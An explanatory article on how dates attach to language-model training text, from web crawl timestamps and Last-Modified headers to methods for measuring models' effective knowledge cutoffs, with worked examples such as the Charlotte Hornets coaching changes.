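# Timestamps in pretraining data and whether language models can tell when they learned something

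## Four dates that a piece of text can have

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is, and a chatbot writes its replies by choosing one continuation after another. The facts it can state about presidents, prices or basketball coaches come from its training text, much of which is from the web. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Set the Clock* that this text comes from many years and mostly lacks any explicit link to one of them. A model may therefore have learned the names of a former coach and the present one with no label to show which is which. Researchers have begun to test whether models can tell them apart anyway, and whether a model keeps any internal trace of when it learned each name. Their experiments are easy to misread because "when" can refer to several different dates.

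### How a model is made

Pretraining is the longest phase of training. Software first splits a very large collection of text, the corpus, into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model goes through the corpus in batches, predicting one token at a time. After each batch, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. For example, in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens, in 600,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each.

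Before training, developers usually deduplicate and shuffle the corpus, and both processes affect its dates. Deduplication removes text that occurs more than once. Fabre and colleagues, for instance, discarded any paragraph that was less than 20% new. Shuffling puts the remaining texts in random order, so a recipe from 2012 and a match report from 2023 may fall in the same training step, and the mix of material stays roughly constant throughout training.

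Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while turning an input into a prediction. Unlike the parameters, they change with every input, and researchers examine them to find out what information about the input is available to the model.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

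perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token) over all N tokens ),

so that a perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. It tends to rise when the text is newer than the training data. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018 and had it fill in missing names and dates in other articles. Its perplexity was 11.7 on articles from the same years and 14.4 on articles from 2019 and 2020.

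### One page about a basketball coach

Fabre and colleagues illustrate their test of dated facts with the Charlotte Hornets, an American basketball team whose head coach was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. A web page from 2019 might contain the sentence "James Borrego is the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets" and stay online unchanged. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, could copy the page in 2019 and again in 2024, and a developer could later train a model on it. The sentence would then have four different dates.

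Its **valid time** is the period during which the fact is true. Borrego took the job in May 2018 and lost it on 22 April 2022, as Sports Illustrated's *Hornets Fire Coach James Borrego* (2022) reported. Steve Clifford, who had coached the team from 2013 to 2018, then came back for two seasons. The Hornets hired Lee in May 2024, and he was still in charge in late October 2026, when Sports Illustrated's *Everything Charles Lee Said After Taking Down the Miami Heat* (2026) appeared. Valid time does not depend on any text about the fact. It can include separate periods, as with Clifford's two stints as coach.

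Zhao and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. They attach to a question q a list of answers, each with a start t_s and an end t_e, and define the correct answers at time t as

A(q, t) = { a : t_s ≤ t ≤ t_e }.

The question "Who coaches the Hornets?" has no correct answer without a date, because the answer is Borrego for 2019, Clifford for 2023 and Lee for 2026. People supply the date without noticing, by assuming that the speaker means now.

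The **creation date** is the date on which somebody wrote or first published the text, here 2019. It falls within Borrego's tenure, as expected for a present-tense sentence, but a 2025 retrospective on his dismissal would have a creation date three years after the valid time ended. Dhingra and colleagues caution that an article's publication date may not match the period of the events in it, since journalists also write about history and future events. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) draws the same distinction between "creation time" and "focus time", the time a text is about.

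A reader still needs the creation date to interpret the text. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, gives the example of an article from August 2015 in which "today" and "next week" have a definite meaning only relative to the day of publication. The word "is" in the Borrego sentence works the same way. It was accurate when the author typed it, but someone who takes it to refer to 2024 will draw a false conclusion.

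The **crawl date** is when the crawler downloaded the page. The Borrego page has two, in 2019 and 2024. The text must have existed by the crawl date, but the 2024 download alone doesn't show whether the page was written that morning or fifteen years earlier. If deduplication keeps only one of the two copies, that choice determines whether the sentence is dated 2019 or 2024 in the corpus. Good creation dates would be more useful to developers, but *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* describes the timestamps of most web documents as missing or untrustworthy. The crawl date is often the only date left, for example in the records of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

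**Training order** is the position in training at which the model processed the text. Suppose shuffling puts the Borrego page in step 412,000 of 600,000 and a 2024 page about Lee in step 9,000. The model then processes the appointment of the new coach long before the page about the old one. Another shuffle of the same corpus would produce different step numbers, also unrelated to calendar dates.

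### What a model learns from undated text

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus. If the creation date t is not part of the input, the model has to cover all dates with a single distribution, and the rules of probability determine what that distribution looks like:

p(answer | question) = Σₜ p(t | question) × p(answer | question, t).

Here t runs over the years in which people wrote the training text. Among the passages that resemble the question, p(t | question) is the share written in year t, and p(answer | question, t) is how often those from that year give the answer. The result mixes the answers from all years, giving more weight to years with more text on the matter. The equation holds exactly for frequencies in a corpus, but it is an idealisation for an actual model, because models generalise and do not simply reproduce counts. Dhingra and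 colleagues call the effect "averaging" and expect it to leave a model with low confidence in each correct answer.

Some invented numbers show how an outdated answer can win. Let 20 new pages name the Hornets' coach in every year from 2018 to 2024, and let all of them stay online. The corpus combines five crawls, one from the end of each year from 2020 to 2024, without deduplication. A page from 2018, 2019 or 2020 then enters the corpus five times, a page from 2021 four times, and so on down to a page from 2024, which enters once. That makes 500 copies. Rounding the tenures to whole years, 380 of them come from Borrego's time, 100 from Clifford's and 20 from Lee's, which gives weights of 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04. Assume also that nine pages in ten name the coach of their own period and the tenth names his predecessor. The probability of Borrego is then

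0.76 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.704,

while Lee gets 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036.

| Case | Borrego | Clifford | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date, every copy counts | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| No date, each page counts once | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The model receives the date 2024 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Perfect deduplication more than triples Lee's probability, but Borrego's is still much higher because he held the job for longer during the period the corpus covers. With the date, the same pages give the right answer nine times in ten, so the corpus already contained the information, and summing over the years obscured it.

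The assumption that old pages accumulate is realistic. Fabre and colleagues note that crawls from 2020 onwards contain pages from 2018 that were still online, and they suspect this repetition is why their shuffled model did best on older facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) provides independent evidence that repetition matters to recall. It found that how often a fact appears in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

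Real models make the predicted errors. Dhingra and colleagues compared a model that received the year with one that trained on the same news without it. The undated model named Zinedine Zidane instead of Carlo Ancelotti as head coach of Real Madrid in 2015, and Janet Yellen instead of Jerome Powell as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019. According to them, it often falls back on whichever name was more common or newsworthy over the whole period. These are selected examples, and a model without a year in its input could hardly have given different answers for different years, so they illustrate the averaging but don't show how common it is.

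*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It asked four pretrained models about each change, with and without a date in the question. Without a date, every model gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor in 53 to 54% of cases, slightly worse than chance. In some cases, a model could produce the newer name but favoured the older one when the question had no date. Putting a date before the question in these cases produced the newer name 61 to 81% of the time, much as the last row of the table would suggest. However, the researchers had selected these cases beforehand, and by their count such conflicts made up only 4 to 10% of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name at all. Averaging does cause some outdated answers, but these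 figures don't show that it is the main cause.

### Dates that the wording gives away

The weights p(t | question) are seldom flat, because wording changes over the years and often indicates a date that nobody wrote down. ABC News' *Charlotte Hornets hire Celtics assistant coach Charles Lee* mentions the player Brandon Miller's rookie averages. Miller joined the team in 2023, so a passage with that detail cannot come from Borrego's time. A question about "the coach of Brandon Miller's Hornets" would therefore put weight only on 2023 and 2024. With the page counts above, Borrego falls to 0.07 and Lee rises to 0.30, but Clifford, who is the wrong answer, now ranks first at 0.63.

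Statistical methods have long used such clues. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) describes a system that calculates typical word frequencies for each period and assigns a document to the period whose vocabulary it most resembles. Language models can also infer a text's date. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) describes a model trained on 19th-century newspapers with the year in front of every passage. When the researchers hid the year of an 1856 passage on the Crimean War, the model's top guesses were 1854, 1855 and 1856.

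Both systems, however, had correct dates to learn from. A model pretrained on undated text has to learn which vocabulary belongs to which year from the few passages that mention a year. In the news corpus of Dhingra and colleagues, about 3.9% of sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year in which the article appeared. These are small shares, but a few per cent of a corpus of trillions of tokens is still a great deal of text.

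### Calendar time and training order

Whether a language model can tell when it learned something is two questions. The first is whether it can tell when a fact was true (the fact's valid time), for example by assigning Borrego to the years from 2018 to 2022. A model might do this from context and wording, with no memory of its training. The second is whether it can tell when in its own training it encountered the fact, such as early or late, or before or after some other fact. The text itself contains no clue to when the model encountered it.

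In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied training order by itself. They fine-tuned a small model on several sets of facts, one after another, and looked for traces of that order using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. When they mixed all the sets from the start as a control, the probes did no better than chance (50%), as expected when there is no order to detect.

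In shuffled pretraining, even a perfect record of training order would not show when a fact became true. A model that could report the step at which it processed each page would place Lee at step 9,000 and Borrego at step 412,000, and a reader who took those steps as chronological would wrongly conclude that Lee came first. Training order can match the order of events only if the developer presents the corpus chronologically. With web crawls, that usually means sorting by crawl date, which would put the 2024 copy of the Borrego page alongside news of Lee's appointment.

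## Which dates Common Crawl records, and how far they can be trusted

Many web pages have a publication date, but processing removes it, so developers have only the crawl date. Much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, whose archive holds more than 100 billion pages from 2008 onwards (Thompson, 2024, *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*). Common Crawl publishes the pages in periodic snapshots, each a new download of roughly three billion pages.

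### One recipe, from server to training set

Common Crawl's crawler downloaded a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from allrecipes.co.uk on 15 October 2021, at 21:20:12 UTC. The recipe later became part of FineWeb, a large open corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, and the *FineWeb Datasheet* uses it as its sample record.

A server's reply to a crawler begins with HTTP headers, a few lines of technical information. One of them, Last-Modified, may give the time the page last changed. The page's HTML code follows the headers and often contains a publication date, either in the visible text or in hidden metadata. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (Klein, Balakireva and Van de Sompel, 2018) gives the example of a New York Times article whose "datePublished" metadata entry contains the date 9 December 2017 and a time exact to the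 second.

Common Crawl keeps all of this in its WARC files, which contain the complete request and reply. It also offers smaller WET files with only the text of each page, so a developer who starts from those doesn't have the headers or the hidden metadata. A separate index has one line for each download. According to Thompson, each line gives the address, the time of the download, the file type, a checksum of the content, the languages and a few technical fields, but no Last-Modified date. In Thompson's example, the fifth edition of the XML specification appeared in 2008, but the only date in its index entry is 13 June 2021, when the crawler fetched it. Thompson has since released the *Common Crawl URL index for August 2019 with Last-Modified timestamps*, which adds the servers' dates for the roughly 18% of entries that have one.

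For FineWeb, Hugging Face went back to the WARC files because it considered the text in the WET files too poor for training. It extracted the text with Trafilatura, a program that can also return a page's publication date, but FineWeb has no field for that date. Each record contains the text, an identifier, the snapshot name, the URL, the crawl date, the WARC file path, the language, a confidence score for the language and the number of tokens. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a different FineWeb page back to its capture by Common Crawl and found that FineWeb's date matched the capture time to the second. The recipe's record therefore shows exactly when the crawler fetched the page, but not when the cook wrote it. The text doesn't help to date the recipe either, since it credits the crushed peanuts to "Tony, one of the Wedgwood chefs" without giving a year.

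Some records lack even a crawl date. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page displays documents from a 2013 snapshot in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, and their date field is empty. The names of the archive files supply the missing crawl date, 16 May 2013, but several of the texts are much older:

| Document | Clue to its date | Age at the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine article on winning science fairs | "Dec, 1960" in the title | 52 years |
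| Florida newspaper editorial on discrimination | 1990-01-19 in the address | 23 years |
| Kentucky newspaper column on the Supreme Court | 2005-10-13 in the address | 7 years |
| Advice sheet for parents | "Updated March 2011" in the text | at least 2 years |
| Abstract from an astronomy conference | "Tuesday, June 09" in the text | unclear |

The astronomers left out the year, and the weekday isn't enough to identify it, because 9 June fell on a Tuesday in 1992, 1998 and 2009. Two of the other clues appear only in the URL, which developers usually leave out of the training text.

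Cleaning can also delete clues to a page's date from the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audits C4, an older corpus whose filters drop every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. That rule usually removes lines such as "Updated March 2011". Newer corpora have more fields but no better dates. One Hugging Face corpus has 23 fields per document, including scores for the quality of scanned text and counts of duplicates, but only one of them is a date.

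Some researchers settle for the snapshot date. *SciTBERT* (2026), which describes a family of models for scientific text, treats the snapshot's year as the year a FineWeb-Edu document was produced. This rule would date the 1960 science-fair article to 2013.

### What the Last-Modified header is worth

The WARC files still contain the servers' own dates, so a developer could retrieve them. However, the meaning of the Last-Modified header depends on the server and the kind of page, according to the HTTP/1.0 standard (reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia). It may be the time a stored file last changed or the time a database record was last updated. For a page that combines several parts, it may be the time of the latest change to any of them, so a new sidebar item can give an old article a recent date.

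Most servers don't send the header. Thompson found it in about 17% of successful responses, both in the August 2019 snapshot and in a sample from September 2023. The sample consisted of two of the hundred segments into which Common Crawl divides each snapshot, chosen because their mix of languages was closest to that of the whole. Of the sample's roughly 69 million responses, 12 million had the header. More than 10 million of these headers gave a date in 2023, and only 1.3 million gave an earlier one. The earlier dates make up 11% of the headers and about 2% of all responses. The useful share is somewhat higher than 2%, because a header from February 2023 would also have been informative in September, but most of the 2023 dates fell on the days of the crawl.

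Thompson then compared the header with the time of the crawl for 7.4 million responses from those days. The two times were identical in 53% of cases and at most three seconds apart in 70%. Authors do not finish millions of pages just as a crawler arrives. The servers probably assemble these pages on request, using a program that takes the article from a database, puts it into a template and stamps the result with the current time. Such a header only repeats the crawl date, even if the article is fifteen years old.

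Other headers are plainly wrong. In Thompson's data, the differences also cluster at whole hours, such as four or five hours before the crawl, as would happen if American servers reported local time without naming the time zone. Another 0.1% of the headers in the 2019 snapshot gave dates impossibly early or in the future. About 365,000 headers in that snapshot were dated 24 April 2005, compared with 215 for the day before, and almost all of them gave the same second, 04:29:37. They came from more than 31,000 domains, mostly in Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet countries. Thompson removed them from the analysis without finding the cause.

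Many servers deliberately report dates that are too recent so that search engines will keep coming back, according to *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013). A header can also mislead even when nobody intends it to. The paper reproduces the headers of a blog post that has February 2012 in its address but a Last-Modified date of 27 February 2013.

An old date in this header is therefore more useful than a recent one. If it is correct, the page has not changed since then, so the text is at least that old. A recent date can appear on text of any age. Nobody appears to have repeated Thompson's count on a later snapshot, so the figures for 2023 are the best available.

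### What a crawl date guarantees

Since a text must exist before a crawler can download it, the crawl date is an upper bound:

creation date ≤ crawl date.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this bound in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimated how much of the web contains AI-generated text, using 71 snapshots from between January 2019 and August 2026. A page captured in 2019 cannot have been written by a chatbot released in late 2022. To measure how often their detection software wrongly flagged human writing, they used snapshots from before 2022 as a control group, assuming that very little of the text in them was AI-generated.

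There is no matching lower bound, because a snapshot contains everything the crawler found, new or old. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contain text that AI wrote or edited, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They present it as a share of what was on the web at the time, not of new writing. They also cite work by Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles was about stable over roughly the same period. The two results cover different kinds of pages, and both can be true. The AI share of all pages keeps rising as long as it is higher among new pages than among existing ones, even if the share among new pages has levelled off.

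Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of the pages in C4, which comes from a single snapshot taken in April 2019. They drew a million of its addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, had first indexed each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl. However, the Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, and the pages it missed may have a different age distribution.

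The date of a page's first capture can also be too late or too early for its text. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the Internet Archive sometimes reaches a page many months after its creation, which makes the text look too recent. The text may also have changed since the first capture, in which case the date is too early. For example, if a newspaper's front page has kept the same address for twenty years, its first capture would make this morning's headlines look twenty years old.

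Several captures of the same page can solve this problem. If a sentence is missing from a 2019 capture and present in one from 2021, somebody added it in between. SalahEldeen and Nelson describe a 2007 method by Jatowt and colleagues that splits a page into its elements and searches the archived versions for the first appearance of each. The search is quick because each step halves the number of versions left. SalahEldeen and Nelson used the same technique to find when a link first appeared on a page, and needed fewer than 15 steps even for CNN.com, which had more than 23,000 captures. The method works only where an archive has saved the page often enough. It gives the date on which a passage reached that page, which for the science-fair article would be decades after 1960.

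### Recovering a publication date

For a page that is still online, Klein and colleagues first look for a date in the address. News sites often put one there, as in a CNN address that contains "2017/12/09". They then look for a date in the HTML and search for early mentions of the page elsewhere on the web. They use the earliest date they find, and discard the page if they find none.

Barbaresi (2020) describes htmldate, a free and widely applicable tool for the HTML step. It first checks the page's header for the metadata fields that common publishing systems use. It then searches the whole page for elements that typically contain dates, such as "time". As a last resort, it looks for dates in the text, where the user can choose between a fast mode, which accepts only precise patterns, and an extensive mode, which collects every possible date and selects the most plausible.

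The developers' own *Evaluation*, a page in htmldate's documentation, reports a test on 1,000 web pages from June 2026. The extensive mode found the right day for 90.3% of them and the fast mode for 86.1%, while none of the competing programs got above 68%. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out what happened to the other pages:

| Mode | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
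|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 903 | about 91 | about 6 |
| Fast | 861 | about 71 | about 68 |

The extensive mode nearly always returns a date, but about one in eleven is wrong. When sorting a corpus, a wrong date can do more harm than a missing one, because a developer can set undated pages aside but can't identify misdated ones.

These percentages do not carry over to the web as a whole. The test contains only pages whose date a person could clearly determine, which might have excluded the crème brûlée recipe, and most of the pages come from collections of German web pages. When a page has no publication date, a program should return none, but one that collects every possible date may return the year of a copyright notice or of some event in the text. The benchmark does not measure how often that happens. Better software also does not explain all of the rise in accuracy from 86.5% in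 2023, because the developers corrected some of the reference dates as well.

Evidence from outside the page can help where the HTML has no date. SalahEldeen and Nelson reasoned that links, posts and archive copies all come after the page they refer to. Each one is therefore an upper bound on the creation date, and the earliest is the tightest:

estimated date = min(t₁, t₂, …, t₆).

The tool Carbon Date estimated when a web page was created by taking the earliest of six dates: the first Twitter post linking to it, the first use of a link-shortening service, the first archive copy, the date in Google's search index, the first link from another page and the Last-Modified header. For mementoweb.org, the header gave April 2012 and the first shortened link March 2011, but the tool chose 30 September 2009, when an archive first saved a copy.

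In a test on 1,200 pages with known dates, the method produced an estimate for 910 (75.9%) and the exact day for 393 (32.8%). It would probably do worse on obscure pages, because the sample included many news articles, blogs and videos, which people share soon after publication. Web archives alone would not have been enough. In earlier work by the same group, the share of pages with at least one archived copy ranged from 16% to 79%, depending on where the researchers had found the addresses. The method also has to query several outside services for every page, so a corpus of billions of pages would require billions of queries.

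Recovering dates is practical when a project is small enough and can discard pages. In June 2025, GDELT, a database of world news, had a gap of about two and a half weeks. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes how researchers reconstructed the missing part from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They recorded capture dates and publication dates separately, took the publication dates from the pages' metadata, and accepted only articles with a date inside the gap. Applying the same rule to a general web corpus would remove every page without a publication date in its metadata.

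If neither the page nor its surroundings contain a date, the wording is the only evidence left. Piryani and colleagues mention a 2008 system that added grammatical categories and typical word combinations to the word frequencies used by earlier dating methods.

### Sources with better dates

News is the easiest material to date if it is crawled soon after publication. Common Crawl runs a separate news crawl, which finds articles through feeds that publishers update as they publish. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed the entire news crawl from August 2016 to April 2026, about 1.36 billion articles, and extracted publication dates with Trafilatura. They counted articles per month by crawl date and by publication date, and the two counts usually differed by less than a million, against an average of 11.6 million articles a month. Most articles entered the archive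 in the month they were published, so the crawl date is a good substitute for the creation date in this collection.

Monthly totals can agree even when some individual dates are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The collection has nothing from before 2016, and it shrank from mid-2023, when many publishers began to block crawlers. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept duplicates on purpose, so an agency report that several newspapers reprinted can appear under several dates.

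Scholarly papers often have more than one formal date. On arXiv, a public repository of research papers, the posting date is clear, but authors can later replace the text with a revised version. A journal article can have one date for when it first appeared online and another for its issue. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate language models, included articles from issues dated in the future. It used the online date where it could be established, and fell back on the conference date for some conference papers.

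*SciTBERT* dates patents by their year of application, which the authorities register. But Dodge and colleagues point out that Google Patents, the largest single website in C4, contains machine translations of foreign patents, some of them from scanned paper. For these patents, the year of application is correct for the invention, but the English wording comes from translation software that may be decades newer.

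Wikipedia has the most detailed record. As Klein and colleagues note, it stores every version of every article with the exact time of the edit. But a corpus typically includes only one version of each article, with one date. In FineWiki, a Wikipedia corpus described on cnb.cool, the article on the Soviet 10th Tank Corps has the modification date 26 July 2023. That is the date of the last edit, which may have been minor, and most of the article's sentences may be much older. Klein and colleagues found that editing of the article on the 2015 San Bernardino attack slowed sharply 80 days after its creation. An edit years later would give all of that early text a new date. With the full version history, a developer could date each sentence separately, but would have to process every version.

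Even professionally catalogued books can lack a usable date. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) examined the catalogue records of 1,075,899 volumes from Harvard Library and found no valid date for 32.2% of them. Some records had an empty date field or the placeholder 9999. Others had "18uu", meaning some year in the 1800s. The researchers excluded these partial dates, although knowing the century would be enough for some purposes. They also excluded periodicals, because the catalogue gives the years a journal was published rather than the year of each volume.

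Even a valid catalogue date normally refers to the edition, so an 1890 printing of *Hamlet* is dated 1890. Like a crawl date, a printing date is only an upper bound on when the text was written. About 60% of the Harvard volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, and some of these are surely reprints of older works.

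## Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

A developer who cannot date the individual texts in a corpus still knows when collection stopped. Most developers publish that month, or one close to it, as the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that its knowledge of that source matches best. They give the example of someone asking for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. In several of the models they tested, the effective cutoff was years earlier than the stated one.

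### What developers state

Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for many of its Claude models. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* defines the "training data cutoff" as the date the data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, has a training data cutoff of March 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two dates are six months apart.

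Anthropic does not always distinguish between the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. Another of its pages says Sonnet 4's knowledge is most extensive and reliable up to March 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* says the training data ends in January 2026, while the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says it ends in August 2025.

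Some developers, such as Mistral, have published no cutoff date for their models, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Researchers who need one have to rely on tests. *Re-Search* (2026), for example, uses a measured cutoff of December 2024 for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even when a developer states a date, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that the model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. The release date is a safer limit on what a model knows, unless the developer adds newer information to the instructions that precede each conversation.

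### Finding the date that fits best

Cheng and colleagues tested two kinds of source. Wikipedia articles change over time, so they took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited ones and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. News articles mostly stay the same while new ones accumulate, so they collected 500 New York Times articles published in each month from January 2016 to July 2020.

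They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every Wikipedia version and the first 256 tokens of every news article. For each month m, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest to get P(m). Perplexities of different models are not comparable, so they rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity(m) = (P(m) − min P) / (max P − min P).

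The effective cutoff is the month with the value 0. If a model predicts the March 2020 wording of the article on Liverpool better than the 2017 or 2023 wording, its training data probably contained more text resembling the March 2020 version. The low part of the curve is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates. The rescaling also hides the size of the effect, because every curve runs from 0 to 1 even if the best and worst months hardly differ.

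On news, the method gave the expected result. It could test only models with web data ending in 2020, and their perplexity began to rise early that year. The Wikipedia results varied much more:

| Model | Newest web snapshot | Wikipedia copy added by the developer | Best-fitting Wikipedia date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | February 2023 | none | about January 2020 |
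| LLaMA | 2020 | August 2022 | a few months before RedPajama's |
| RedPajama | January 2023 | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| OLMo | June 2023 | March 2023 | later than RedPajama's |

RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted Wikipedia's 2019 wording best. Model size made little difference. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all predicted text from the same date best, as did three sizes of LLaMA. The estimates also stayed stable with far fewer articles, as long as there were more than about 50 per month.

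A model may know facts from after its best-fitting date. RedPajama also processed the 2023 articles and may have learned many facts from them. The method measures wording, and a model can predict an old phrasing well but still give the new fact when asked. It also requires the probability of every token, which companies often don't disclose for their commercial models. Researchers still use the method on open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared best-fitting dates with signs such as the verb tense a model prefers, using published estimates for eight models and repeating the measurement for five others.

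### Why the effective cutoff lags

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched almost four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the same Wikipedia articles. For each topic, they retrieved the ten most similar documents. They counted a document as a copy if changing less than a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of the monthly versions, and dated it to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama's corpus, more than 80% of the copies were of versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl. The model's perplexity was lowest around the dates of these older copies.

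"Dated Data" (Cheng et al., 2024) identifies two reasons why a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. First, new Common Crawl snapshots contain old text. A snapshot from 2023 includes Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Second, deduplication misses many copies. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from wikipedia.org, but Wikipedia articles remained on other sites. The C4 corpus contained two documents that differed only in their spacing, and RedPajama contained exact duplicates even after deduplication. Versions of one article from different years are even harder to catch, because they share most of their content but not their exact wording.

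Deduplication can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia's developers also trained a version on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies. That version had no sharp minimum in March 2020 and an earlier effective cutoff. Developers can therefore move the effective cutoff of a source by repeating the version they want, and can accidentally undo this by removing duplicates.

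These explanations depend on access to the training data. Marc Marone says in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by OLMo's developer, Ai2, that his team also tested closed models but could not verify its findings about them.

### Questions with a different answer each year

Zhao and colleagues looked at answers instead of wording. Their dataset, TAQA, has 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They took the answers from Wikipedia tables with a date column and had GPT-4 write the questions. In a manual check of 200 questions, 185 were correct.

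"Set the Clock: Temporal Alignment of Pretrained Language Models" (2024) asked models questions whose answers change over time, without giving a date, and compared each reply with the right answer for every year. It scored each comparison with F1, which measures how many words the two have in common. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 with data up to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019.

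Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model answer as of a target year. The simplest method added "as of year y, the answer is" to the question and gave five examples with answers from that year. A second method fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with the target year's answers but no mention of any date. They selected questions that the model had come closest to answering correctly in ten attempts, so that fine-tuning would bring out existing knowledge instead of adding new facts. A third method trained the model to use the most recent year for which it had an answer.

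All the methods helped, and fine-tuning to the target year worked better than prompting. Performance on 2022 answers rose by up to 62% relative to the original model. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model had probably already learned many of the newer answers but did not output them by default. Practice with this type of question could explain some of the gain, but not why fine-tuning towards 2010 raised performance on that year's answers to as much as 2.8 times the original level.

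The tuned models did better on 2021 than on 2022. Llama 2's data covered only part of 2022. Zhao and colleagues also suspected that recent years were underrepresented in the data, but left that question to future work.

### Questions about single events

Newer tests work on any chatbot because they use only its answers. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) started from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel in early December 2024. Another language model scores each answer from 0 (no agreement with the reference answer) to 2 (full agreement). The instructions tell the tested model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know.

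The researchers put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops with a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into segments so as to minimise a total cost, which in a common form is

Σ (score − mean of its segment)² + β × number of changepoints.

A new changepoint reduces the first term, because each segment's mean then fits its scores better. Because of the penalty β, the algorithm adds a changepoint only if the improvement is large enough. A model can have several changepoints, which Pęzik and colleagues interpret as partial cutoffs, perhaps from different phases of training.

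Claude Sonnet 4 has four dates in their results. The developer's date is January 2025, the model itself named April 2024, and the test found changepoints in February 2023 and December 2024:

| Events | Average score | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

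The last drop agrees well with Anthropic's date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may mark the end of a first round of pretraining, followed by more selective additions. More frequent refusals could also explain the earlier drop. If a refusal scores 0, Sonnet 4's average score on the questions it did answer was 1.25 / 0.713 = 1.75 before February 2023 and 0.93 / 0.532 = 1.75 afterwards. Its answers were just as good in the second period, but it gave fewer of them. It may have refused more often because it knew less, or because it was more cautious about recent events.

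Refusals are a general problem for such tests. *TiEBe* (2025), which measures recall of notable world events, found that the model Sabiá-3 declined to answer unusually many questions even about events before its stated cutoff.

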